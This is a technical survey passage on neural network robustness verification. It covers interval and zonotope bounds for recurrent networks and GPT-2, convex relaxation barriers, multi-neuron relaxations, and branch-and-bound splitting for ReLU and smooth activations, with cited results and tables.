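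To choose a plane, the verifier Prover (2021) samples points on the surface, uses linear programming to find the plane with the smallest total distance to them, and then shifts that plane if it cuts through the surface between samples. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) proposes choosing the two planes so that the solid between them has a small volume and a small surface area. The volume is the area of the box times the distance between the planes at its centre. As a stand-in for surface area, the paper's tool, DeepPrism, adds up how far each plane's corners lie above or below its centre. In a search over weights in steps of 0.001, a weight of 0.674 on the distance and 0.326 on the corner term gave the best results.

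Choosing the two planes jointly gives the same result as choosing them separately, because both terms split into a part for the upper plane and a part for the lower one. Lin and colleagues nevertheless present the joint choice as the main advance over Prover. Minimising the volume is also the same as minimising the average distance to the surface, which Prover approximates by sampling. The new element is the preference for flatter planes. DeepPrism can also fit planes to as many as 16 parts of the box and tune a mixture of them. It verified more than earlier tools on four datasets, covering images, speech and sentiment.

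Better planes reduce the error of one step, but the verifier uses the resulting state as input to the next step, where the error enters every gate again. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that this can ruin a box analysis even without gates. In its example, each step rotates a two-number state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by 15% and adds an input between −ε and ε. The state never moves further than 4.7ε from zero. But the box has to grow to contain the rotated box, as with the diamond in the earlier two-layer example, and its width increases by about 20% per step. After 50 steps it includes values up to about 23,000ε. The paper also constructs an LSTM with two units whose state varies only in proportion to ε, while the width of its box approaches a limit of at least 0.94 for every ε above 0.

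The same happens in trained networks. Xie and Alanwar trained LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler gated type) with two layers of width 64 on film reviews, then perturbed one word and measured the largest perturbation that each verifier could certify. When the word was 16 steps before the end, the largest perturbation the box could certify was less than 1/8,000 of that for the last word, and at 128 steps or more it certified nothing. The interval computation amplified small changes by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word, although the networks themselves typically damped them over time.

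Verifiers that track relations between neurons stayed precise over more steps. For most reviews, zonotopes with up to 2,048 error terms still certified at least a tenth of the last-word perturbation at 128 steps with the GRU and at 512 steps with the LSTM. CROWN did so at 64 steps on all 20 reviews tested, but took almost three minutes to compute each bound.

Some newer recurrent networks avoid the build-up. In Mamba and minGRU, the factor that multiplies the old state is never negative and depends on the layer's input but not on the state. Xie and Alanwar prove that once the verifier has intervals for these factors and for what each step adds, carrying a box from step to step loses no further precision. In their experiments, the looseness of the bounds hardly changed between 256 and 4,096 words of preceding text. The bounds were still very loose, because the layers that compute the factors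 lose precision in the usual ways. For very small perturbations, the computed loss of margin was between about 500 and 178,000 times what the network's actual sensitivity implied. When the perturbation allowed synonyms in place of the words, the verifier could not certify any of the normally trained models on any review.

### How large a transformer can be certified?

The six-layer models of Liu and colleagues have roughly 9 million weights, not counting the word vectors. Zhang, Huang and colleagues worked with much larger models, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and GPT-2 medium with 355 million. Their strictest results concern only the first attention layer. For 60 sentences that mention a name twice, they asked whether a head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token when every token's vector moves by up to ε. At ε = 0.0005, one head passed on all 60 sentences and another passed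 on only one, although earlier research had assigned both the same role. At ε = 0.002, all four heads they tested failed.

Beyond the first layer, the method replaces the preceding layers with a linear approximation and estimates its error by sampling, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. No counterexample was found in 450 checks. The paper also derives an analytical bound on the error, but the reported figures use the sampled estimate. Sampling can miss the point where the error is largest, so these results are weaker than the proofs of a sound verifier. On GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while sampling and attacks found no violation in 90.9%. Each case took about 45 minutes.

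The perturbations are also tiny. Zhang, Huang and colleagues calculate that an ε between 0.001 and 0.002 reaches 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest other token, so a proof for perturbations of that size doesn't cover replacing even one word.

The language models in use are far larger. GPT-NeoX, released openly in 2022, has 20 billion parameters, 56 times as many as GPT-2 medium, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger still. Memory is one obstacle to verifying models of this size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) report in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations of CROWN and α-CROWN have to keep all the weights and bound coefficients on a single graphics processor. They spread them over several. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT as a step towards an abstract domain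 for large GPT models. But more memory doesn't make the bounds tighter, and every layer still loses precision in products, softmax and normalisation.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that researchers mostly offer other kinds of assurance for models of that size. Some prove properties of a filter placed around the model, others give statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts, and others monitor the model's actions while it runs. None of these methods proves what the network itself will do on every input in a region.

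## Would a tighter convex relaxation remove the incompleteness?

Tighter convex relaxations remove many false alarms, but none removes them all unless it encloses the whole network in one step. The triangle relaxation is already the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU's input and output, so a tighter relaxation has to relate each ReLU to other neurons, whether in the same layer or in different ones.

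### The best single-neuron relaxation

DeepPoly and similar verifiers save time by keeping only part of the triangle and by using imperfect pre-activation bounds, and these shortcuts might cause most of their failures. Salman and colleagues tested this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They described a framework in which a verifier encloses each activation layer between a convex function below and a concave function above, over the box of its pre-activation bounds. DeepZ, DeepPoly, CROWN and several methods based on Lagrange multipliers all fit this framework, so none can give tighter bounds than its best relaxation, which for ReLU networks is a linear program with a triangle at every unstable neuron.

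The best relaxation also requires the best pre-activation bounds, so Salman and colleagues solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one for each wrong label. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either as they are or after some permitted change. The third column gives the range for robust error that an exact solver found with a one-hour limit, and the last two columns give the upper bounds on it that the relaxations could prove.

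| Training | ε | Robust error (exact solver) | Best linear program | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For verification | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| For verification | 0.3 | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

In the second row, the best linear program raised false alarms on 27% to 45% of all test images. Removing the shortcuts lowered the proved limit by only 10 percentage points. The linear program did no better on a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, where it could prove only that the robust error was at most 60.1%, although the actual figure was at most 30.8%. With one hidden layer, the pre-activation bounds are exact, so all of that gap comes from enclosing each ReLU separately.

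Salman and colleagues also measured the largest ε they could certify for ten images per network. For MNIST networks trained normally or against attacks, the smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times as large as this ε. Part of this gap may exist because the attack can miss smaller perturbations.

The barrier almost disappears in the last two rows, where the training method used a relaxation to make the network easier to verify. Salman and colleagues point out that the barrier need not be a problem when training networks for low certified error. But the network in the last row misclassifies 39% of images even without perturbation, so a tight bound on it is of little use.

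### No network for the maximum avoids the barrier

For x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1], the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the larger input, but the triangle relaxation gives it an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network for the maximum of two numbers gets exact bounds from this relaxation on every box of inputs. This is surprising because the exact range is easy to find. The maximum never decreases when an input increases, so evaluating it at the box's lowest and highest corners is enough.

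The proof looks closely at one point on the line x₁ = x₂.

1. A finite ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many pieces and is affine on each. Some point on the line therefore has a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the line.
2. In that neighbourhood, the ReLUs that never switch are affine, and the others depend only on x₁ − x₂. One can merge them layer by layer into a single ReLU without loosening the triangle's bounds. This leaves a network of the form b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + αReLU(x₁ − x₂).
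3. Only one choice of constants makes this form equal the maximum, and it gives the original network, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On any square centred on the line, the triangle's upper bound for that network is too high by half the side of the square.

Every other network for the maximum therefore has at least the same error on some small square.

A verifier can still bound a network exactly on one particular box. Let f be the original network. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − f) also equals the maximum of the inputs on the unit square, and even a box verifier bounds it exactly there. The verifier puts f in [0, 2] and 1 − f in [−1, 1], so the outer ReLU and the final result both lie in [0, 1]. But if both inputs range over [0, 0.5], the outer ReLU is stable and no longer tightens the bound, so the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

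Functions of one input are easier to bound exactly. For example, the absolute value is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and on [−1, 1] the triangle relaxation's two upper lines add up to exactly 1, the true maximum. Baader and colleagues show that every convex piecewise-linear function of one input has a ReLU network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. If the relaxation can bound all the ReLUs in a layer jointly, such a network exists for every continuous piecewise-linear function of one input.

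### Enclosing several neurons together

The toy network from the first section, with p = ReLU(a) and q = ReLU(b) for a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, shows what a joint enclosure adds. Separate triangles give p + q the same upper limit as DeepPoly, 3. But the pairs (a, b) fill only a diamond, in which |a| + |b| ≤ 2. Since ReLU(a) = ½(a + |a|),

p + q = ½(a + b) + ½(|a| + |b|) ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2,

which is exact. With this one extra constraint, a verifier can prove that y₁ − y₂ stays below 3.5, where the box, DeepZ and DeepPoly all raised a false alarm.

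*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced k-ReLU, the first method to search for such constraints systematically. It takes groups of up to k unstable neurons in a layer, encloses the combinations of inputs that each group can receive, and computes the convex hull of those inputs together with the group's outputs. The hull of a whole layer would be tighter, but computing it takes exponential time. Even small groups require a lot of computation, because each hull has 2k dimensions and a layer of 100 neurons contains 161,700 groups of three.

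The verifier PRIMA (Müller, Makarchuk et al., 2021) does this with less computation. It splits each group's input shape by the signs of the inputs, adds the outputs one at a time, and joins the pieces with an approximate hull that may be larger than the exact one but always contains it. This lets it process up to 100 times as many overlapping groups, typically of three to five neurons, and it also works for sigmoid and tanh. Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks.

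Grouping unstable neurons doesn't help with the maximum of two numbers, because that network has only one. k-ReLU then reduces to the triangle and returns 1.5. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found a different way to add information. They enclose a ReLU together with the affine function that feeds it, so the constraints relate the output to each of the separate inputs. For c = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, their formula gives two upper bounds:

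c ≤ x₁ and c ≤ 1 − x₂

The second is the relation that the triangle loses, and it gives the true bound, f = x₂ + c ≤ 1. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call the method a single-neuron relaxation because it encloses one ReLU at a time. The theorem of Baader and colleagues does not apply to it, however, because that theorem covers relaxations that relate a ReLU's output only to its own pre-activation.

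A ReLU with many inputs can have exponentially many of these constraints, but a verifier doesn't need to list them all. Given a candidate solution, it can find the most strongly violated constraint in linear time, add only that one and solve again.

The improvement is only partial for the maximum of three numbers. The second ReLU in that network receives x₂ + c − x₃, and the method encloses this ReLU over a box in which x₂ and c can both be 1, although the verifier has already derived c + x₂ ≤ 1. The resulting upper bound is 1.5. Mao and colleagues define a stronger relaxation that encloses the ReLU over the set of inputs that the earlier constraints allow. Its upper bound is exactly 1 for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1.

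Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built a fast version of their method, FastC2V, which uses back-substitution, and a slower one, OptC2V, which solves linear programs. They tested both on the first 1,000 test images, leaving out misclassified ones. The table shows how many images each method verified. kPoly is the verifier based on k-ReLU, and the last column counts the images on which an attack failed.

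| Network | DeepPoly | Triangle program | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 160 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 259 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 162 | 242 | 274 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR10, small convolutional | 359 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

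On the 6 × 100 network, the triangle program verified 24% of the images that the attack could not break, while OptC2V and kPoly each verified about half. FastC2V also verified more than the triangle program, and took 9 seconds per image instead of 50. So the barrier that Salman and colleagues measured isn't a limit for verifiers in general. The differences are much smaller on the large convolutional network, which was trained with abstract interpretation to make it easier to verify. OptC2V is also slow, taking almost an hour per image on the 9 × 200 network.

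### The universal convex barrier

None of these methods is as tight as a joint relaxation could be. The tightest layer-by-layer relaxation would take the convex hull of each whole layer's inputs and outputs, over all the inputs that the previous layers allow. In a paper first posted in October 2024, Mao and colleagues proved that even this relaxation is incomplete. They have since formalised all their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

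Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and computes

- u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),
- u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),
- f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

Each absolute value takes two more ReLUs, so this is an ordinary ReLU network. The output f is the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances from (u₁, u₂) to (1, 1).

The pairs (u₁, u₂) that the first layer can produce form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes, from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (0, 2). In the triangle, u₁ + u₂ is at most 1, so f = 2 − u₁ − u₂ is at least 1. On a spike, one coordinate is 0 and already contributes 1 to f. The true minimum of f is therefore 1.

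This set isn't convex. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the tips of the spikes, (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where f = 0. The verifier therefore can't compute a lower bound above 0, so it raises a false alarm on the true property "f is at least 0.5".

The constraints for the later layers can't remove the point (1, 1), because they only describe what those layers do to the values they receive, and (1, 1) is a valid input. Excluding it would require a constraint that relates f directly to x₁ and x₂, which a layer-by-layer relaxation doesn't have. The same failure occurs whenever the set of values that some layer can actually reach isn't convex and the rest of the network attains its minimum or maximum over the convex hull only at points outside that set.

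The error can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 increases the gap from 1 to 1,000, but it also widens the network's true range by the same factor. Mao and colleagues therefore give a second construction, in which the verifier's range is arbitrarily many times wider than the true one. For x in [−1, 1], let u₁ = ReLU(x) and u₂ = ReLU(1 − x). The product u₁(u₁ + u₂ − 1) is 0 for every input, but it is 0.25 at (0.5, 1), a point in the convex hull of the reachable pairs (u₁, u₂). A ReLU network can approximate this product as closely as required, so its true range can be tiny while the verifier's range stays wide.

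Unlike the earlier complexity result, this barrier doesn't depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP, and it applies even if the verifier has unlimited time to compute each hull.

### Relaxations that span several layers

A relaxation could also enclose several consecutive layers at once. If it takes the convex hull of the whole network's input-output pairs, its bounds are exact, because the hull has the same smallest and largest output as the set it encloses. But computing that hull is at least as hard as the original verification problem. A compromise would be to enclose only part of the network, such as 90% of the layers.

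Mao and colleagues prove that a relaxation spanning any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% is still incomplete. They take a network such as the one above and insert identity layers, which pass their input on unchanged, between the layer that produces (u₁, u₂) and the layers that compute f. Counting affine and ReLU layers separately, as they do, the example has five layers. Adding 55 identity layers makes 60, and a relaxation that spans 90% of them covers 54 at a time. Since 54 consecutive layers can't span all 55 identity layers, no constraint directly relates the values before the identity layers to the values after them. The only link is the pair (u₁, u₂), for which the verifier again has only a convex set containing (1, 1).

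In practice, a verifier could easily undo such padding by deleting identity layers before it starts. The theorem is still useful because it rules out any guarantee based on a fixed fraction of the layers. It also means that a relaxation limited to any fixed number of layers is incomplete.

### Sigmoid, tanh and other smooth activations

The layer-by-layer result holds for every continuous activation function that isn't a polynomial. Networks with such activations can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so they can approximate the constructions above closely enough that the error remains.

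Extending the result to relaxations that span a fraction of the layers takes more work, because a sigmoid or tanh layer can't pass its input on unchanged. Mao and colleagues prove this extension for activation functions s that meet two further conditions:

- different inputs always give different outputs,
- there are two numbers a < b for which s((a + b)/2) = (s(a) + s(b))/2.

Tanh satisfies the second condition with a = −1 and b = 1, since tanh(0) = 0 is halfway between tanh(−1) and tanh(1). The sigmoid and the arctangent satisfy both conditions too. GELU and Swish fail the first because their graphs fall and then rise, so only the layer-by-layer result applies to them.

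The two conditions make a different kind of padding possible. Suppose real inputs lead to the values −1 and 1 at some layer, and 0 is an impossible value between them. Tanh turns the three values into −0.76, 0 and 0.76, and multiplying by 1.31 restores them. Repeating this pair of layers makes the network as deep as required. At every layer, 0 stays halfway between two real values, so every convex enclosure that contains them also contains 0. The first condition ensures that no real input ever reaches 0. Unlike identity layers, these layers change the values between −1 and 1, so a verifier can't simply delete them.

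For smooth activations, Mao and colleagues prove only that the absolute error can be arbitrarily large. Their result about the ratio of the two ranges is for ReLU networks.

### Rewriting the network

Mao and colleagues also prove a positive result. For every ReLU network and every input region bounded by linear inequalities, there is another ReLU network that computes the same function on that region and that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. The construction leaves the original network as it is and adds a final step that clips its output y to the true range [m, n]:

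m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n)

This equals y for any y between m and n, so the function doesn't change on the region. If the relaxation includes values of y outside that range, the clipping maps them back into it. A joint enclosure of the two ReLUs bounds their difference between 0 and n − m, so the final bounds are exactly m and n.

Building the new network requires knowing m and n, which are the bounds the verifier was supposed to find. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is impractical. They consider it important as a result about expressiveness, because it implies that every continuous piecewise-linear function has some network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly.

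They also present this as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, citing the theorem about the maximum. But that theorem is about networks whose bounds are exact on every box, while the rewritten network only has to be exact on one region. For a single region, nesting the two ReLUs works even with plain boxes:

m + ReLU(n − m − ReLU(n − y))

The inner ReLU's output is never negative, so the outer ReLU's input is at most n − m, and interval arithmetic returns exactly [m, n]. The rewriting theorem therefore doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of relaxation, but the maximum function does. With the relaxation of Mao and colleagues, the single network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has exact bounds on every box, whereas no network that computes the maximum does with the triangle relaxation.

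### Worst cases and trained networks

The universal barrier guarantees that each convex relaxation fails on some network, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. Mao and colleagues designed their networks so that the minimum lies at a point that the convex hull adds. In a trained network, the hull may add many points without changing the smallest or largest output. A robustness proof also doesn't need exact bounds. If the true margin between the right label and every other label is at least 3, a verifier that computes a lower bound of 0.1 still proves robustness.

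The size of the gap on trained networks has to be measured experimentally, and it varies widely. For the networks that Salman and colleagues trained for verification, even the triangle relaxation came within 3 percentage points of the exact robust error. On the 6 × 100 network tested by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, kPoly could not verify 401 images for which the attack found no adversarial example.

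Some of those 401 images may not be robust, and nobody knows how many of the rest a stronger convex relaxation could verify. kPoly uses small groups of neurons, and the full hull of a 100-neuron layer requires too much computation. The paper by Mao and colleagues contains no experiments on trained networks, so it doesn't show how many false alarms would remain with the exact hull of every layer.

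## Can splitting the problem restore completeness?

For ReLU networks, splitting restores completeness, but the search can take exponential time. The verifier divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, and the property holds if it holds in every case. For sigmoid, tanh and other smooth activations, splitting can prove any property that holds by some margin, but it may run forever on a property that holds with no margin.

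### Branch and bound

The method, called branch and bound, starts with an ordinary run of a verifier such as DeepPoly. If the verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm picks an unstable ReLU with input z and splits the problem into two cases, z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0. The ReLU is stable in both cases, so it adds no more error. The verifier then bounds each case again, drops the ones it can prove and splits the rest further.

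One split, on the sign of x₁ − x₂, is enough to prove that the maximum of two numbers, f = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is at most 1. Every single-neuron relaxation gave an upper bound of 1.5. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then f = x₁, and otherwise f = x₂. Both inputs are at most 1, so f is too.

The verifier usually also has to enforce the condition that defines each case. Let a = x₁ − x₂. The network 2ReLU(a) − a computes |a|, which is never negative. In the case a ≥ 0, the network computes a, but the minimum of a over the whole unit square is −1. Getting the correct lower bound, 0, requires the constraint a ≥ 0. A linear program can include this constraint directly, while β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, uses a multiplier β ≥ 0. When a ≥ 0, a − βa is at most a, so the minimum of a − βa over the square is a sound lower bound for this case. Setting β = 1 makes that minimum 0.

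Once the algorithm has fixed every neuron in a case, the network is affine there and a linear program decides the case exactly. There are finitely many neurons, so the search always ends with a proof or a counterexample. But each split can double the number of cases, so 30 unstable neurons can produce more than a billion. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves NP-hardness even for networks with just one layer.

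A good search settles most cases long before it has fixed the state of every neuron, but the number of cases can depend heavily on the order of the splits. Suppose we want to verify that the output is at most 1 for the chain of nine ReLUs that computes the maximum of ten numbers in [0, 1]. Splitting the last ReLU gives one case where the output is x₁₀, which needs no more splits, and one where it is the maximum of the other nine numbers. If the splits continue backwards, DeepPoly needs ten cases. If they start with the first ReLU instead, both cases still contain a maximum of nine numbers, and DeepPoly ends up with 2⁹ = 512 cases.

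*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, by Henriksen and Lomuscio, presents VeriNet, a verifier that splits the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the output bounds. When the relaxed problem has a solution that violates the property, VeriNet starts a gradient search from that solution's input to look for a real counterexample. On MNIST networks, it was about ten times faster than earlier complete verifiers for true properties and about a thousand times faster for false ones.

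### Splitting neurons or splitting inputs

A verifier can also cut the input region into smaller boxes. DeepPoly can prove that the maximum of two numbers is at most 1.2 with three boxes, which come from cutting x₁ twice:

| x₁ | x₂ | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | 1.17 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0, 1] | 1.15 |
| [0.75, 1] | [0, 1] | 1.2 |

DeepPoly cannot prove that f is at most 1 by splitting the input region into finitely many boxes. One box always has (1, 1) as its upper corner, and the ReLU is unstable on that box, so DeepPoly's bound there exceeds 1 however small the box is. Splitting the ReLU into its active and inactive cases is enough to prove the property.

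Input splitting is better than neuron splitting when the network has few inputs, as many controllers do. One cut then narrows the pre-activation bounds of many neurons at once, and input splitting works with any activation function. It is infeasible for images, because even one cut per pixel would produce far too many boxes, so verifiers split neurons instead.

### Tighter bounds need fewer cases

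Mao and colleagues compare relaxations by their partition complexity. This is the largest number of finished cases that branch and bound can produce, over all orders of splitting, when every case must end with bounds that are guaranteed to be exact. With a single-neuron relaxation, the algorithm finishes a case only when every neuron in it is stable. With the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation, it can finish a case as soon as the values that each layer can reach form a convex polytope. This always holds once all neurons are stable, and often holds earlier, so the stronger relaxation never needs more cases.

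In the chain of maxima, after the first ReLU, the pairs (ReLU(x₁ − x₂), x₂) fill a triangle, which is convex, and the same happens at every later step. So the strongest relaxation needs no splits for ten numbers, while the single-neuron count is 512. Mao and colleagues also give an example where both the number of cases and the running time are exponentially smaller than with DeepPoly.

The stronger relaxation is not necessarily faster, because computing its bounds for a single case can take exponential time. A practical verifier also needs less than the definition requires. DeepPoly can prove that the output is at most 1 after ten cases if it splits in the right order.

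Practical tools try to tighten the bounds within each case with less computation. *Clip-and-Verify*, from December 2025, reuses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. Suppose a network's margin must be positive on the unit square, and the verifier has found the lower bound x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. This bound is negative at (0, 0), so it can't prove the property on the whole square. But it does prove it wherever x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, so the verifier only has to check the remaining triangle, where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5.

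Relaxed clipping replaces the square with the smallest box around the triangle, [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5], which is a quarter of its area. Complete clipping keeps the triangle's slanted edge as a constraint and uses it to recompute the bounds of individual neurons. For a neuron with input x₁ + x₂, the small box gives an upper bound of 1, while the constraint gives 0.5. When the algorithm splits neurons instead of inputs, the condition z ≥ 0 gives a similar constraint, because the linear upper bound on z must then also be at least 0.

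Both kinds of clipping avoid general linear-programming solvers. In one comparison, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a commercial solver limited to ten iterations gave similarly accurate bounds but took 2.47 seconds. The table lists the number of cases and total time on three benchmarks that use input splitting. The relaxed version there also clips after each split instead of before it.

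| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stable controllers) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| acasxu (collision avoidance) | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining case took longer. On nn4sys, it halved the number of cases but almost doubled the running time. With clipping, the verifier proved only one more property on acasxu and no more on the other two benchmarks.

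Clipping made more difference on harder control problems. For one model of a quadrotor, the verifier without clipping hadn't finished after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22, after 1.1 billion cases. For a version with a larger input region, only complete clipping finished within three days. On large image networks, where the verifier splits neurons, the gains were moderate. Clipping raised the number of properties proved on a CIFAR100 benchmark from 119 to 126, and from 121 to 131 when combined with BICCOS, a method that adds constraints relating several neurons. At most 168 of the benchmark's properties could be true, since attacks found counterexamples to the others.

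### Cutting a smooth activation

A ReLU needs only one cut, but a tanh neuron has no obvious place to cut and remains curved on every piece. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a framework called GenBaB, which is part of the α,β-CROWN verifier. GenBaB can also cut the inputs of products and divisions, so it works on LSTMs and transformers.

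GenBaB chooses the cut point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two resulting pieces. For tanh on [0, 4], the tightest pair of lines encloses an area of 1.86. Cutting in the middle reduces the total to 0.59, but cutting near 1.3, where the curve still bends strongly, reduces it to 0.34. Before verification, GenBaB computes good cut points for a grid of possible intervals and stores them in a table. Building the table took one to two minutes for networks with a single kind of activation and about 12 minutes for LSTMs and transformers. The same table can be used for every input to a model.

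GenBaB chooses the neuron by estimating how much each possible cut would improve the output bound. Running the whole verifier for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB recomputes only the part of the backward pass between the candidate neuron and the activations it feeds into. It then uses the linear bounds on that neuron, stored during the initial run, to express the output bound in terms of the inputs. An older rule designed for ReLU stops the backward pass near the neuron and ignores the remaining linear term, so its estimates are less accurate.

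Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR10 networks with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. They used up to 100 images per network, leaving out any that plain CROWN could verify or that an attack could break. The table shows how many images were verified as they added each component.

| Network (layers × neurons) | No splitting | Older rule, cuts in the middle | With new neuron choice | With cut-point table |
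|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Most of the improvement on the sine, sigmoid and tanh networks came from choosing well which neuron to split. The choice of cut points mattered most for GELU. Splitting helped little on the deeper tanh network. On two of eight older MNIST networks, splitting verified no additional instances, which Shi and colleagues attribute to initial bounds that were too loose.

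The gains are even larger for vision transformers, but they come mostly from splitting ReLUs rather than smooth operations. On one such model, splitting both raised the number of verified images from 3 to 72, out of at most 92, while splitting only the ReLUs verified 70. On the other three transformers, splitting the smooth operations as well added one or two images each. On LSTMs, which have no ReLUs, splitting added two to five images.

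### When the property only just holds

As the pieces of the input region shrink, a verifier's straight lines approach the curves they enclose, and its bounds approach the exact ones. If a property holds with a positive margin, it can therefore be proved with a finite number of splits, which depends on the margin.

Since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, a network that computes tanh(x) − 2σ(2x) + 1 always outputs 0. A verifier that encloses the two activations separately does not use this identity. On any interval, its upper line for tanh lies above its lower line for the sigmoid term somewhere, so the computed upper bound is positive. With the tightest lines, splitting [−1, 1] into about 20 equal pieces is enough to prove that the output is at most 0.001, and about 200 pieces are enough to prove that it is at most 0.00001. No finite number of pieces is enough to prove that it is at most 0, although this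 is true. A network with more inputs may need far more pieces, because the verifier has to split the range of each input.

Another approach replaces every smooth activation with a piecewise-affine function before verification starts and keeps track of the error. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, do this in four steps:

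1. For each neuron, they compute the best approximation with two pieces, three pieces and so on, along with the largest error of each. Dynamic programming finds the best places for the breakpoints on a fine grid, and bounds on the activation's slope cover what happens between grid points.
2. They bound the error of the whole network by a weighted sum of the neurons' errors.
3. They divide a fixed total number of pieces among the neurons to minimise that sum. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items within a weight limit.
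4. They pass the new network, with an error allowance at each neuron, to a mixed-integer solver. This kind of solver handles the choice between pieces exactly.

The solver's answer is exact for the replacement, but not necessarily for the original network. Suppose the two networks' margins never differ by more than e, and the replacement's smallest margin is m. The original's smallest margin then lies between m − e and m + e. If m is greater than e, the property is true, and if m is less than −e, the input that produces m is a counterexample for the original network. Otherwise, the replacement needs more pieces to reduce e. If the original's smallest margin is positive, any e smaller than half of it is enough for a proof, but if that margin is exactly 0, no positive e is small enough to decide whether the property is true.

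Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, whose activation functions change during training. The networks had 20 to 22,000 parameters. The method consistently produced narrower output ranges than assigning every neuron the same number of pieces, and took roughly the same total time. For small networks, choosing the pieces could take a long time compared with the verification itself, but the same choice can be reused for other input regions. The experiments don't show how the method compares with GenBaB on ordinary sigmoid or GELU networks.

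### Is exact verification of smooth networks undecidable?

Nobody knows whether verification is decidable for sigmoid or tanh networks that run once on a bounded input region, though people sometimes say it is undecidable. The question is closely tied to an old problem in logic.

Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and order. Whether this remains possible after adding the exponential function has been open since the 1950s. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that this problem is equivalent to deciding verification for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the rarer NLReLU, defined as ln(1 + ReLU(x)).

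One direction is straightforward. The statement y = σ(x) is the same as (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ, so an algorithm for arithmetic with exponentials could verify the network. For the other direction, they build a logarithm out of activations. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

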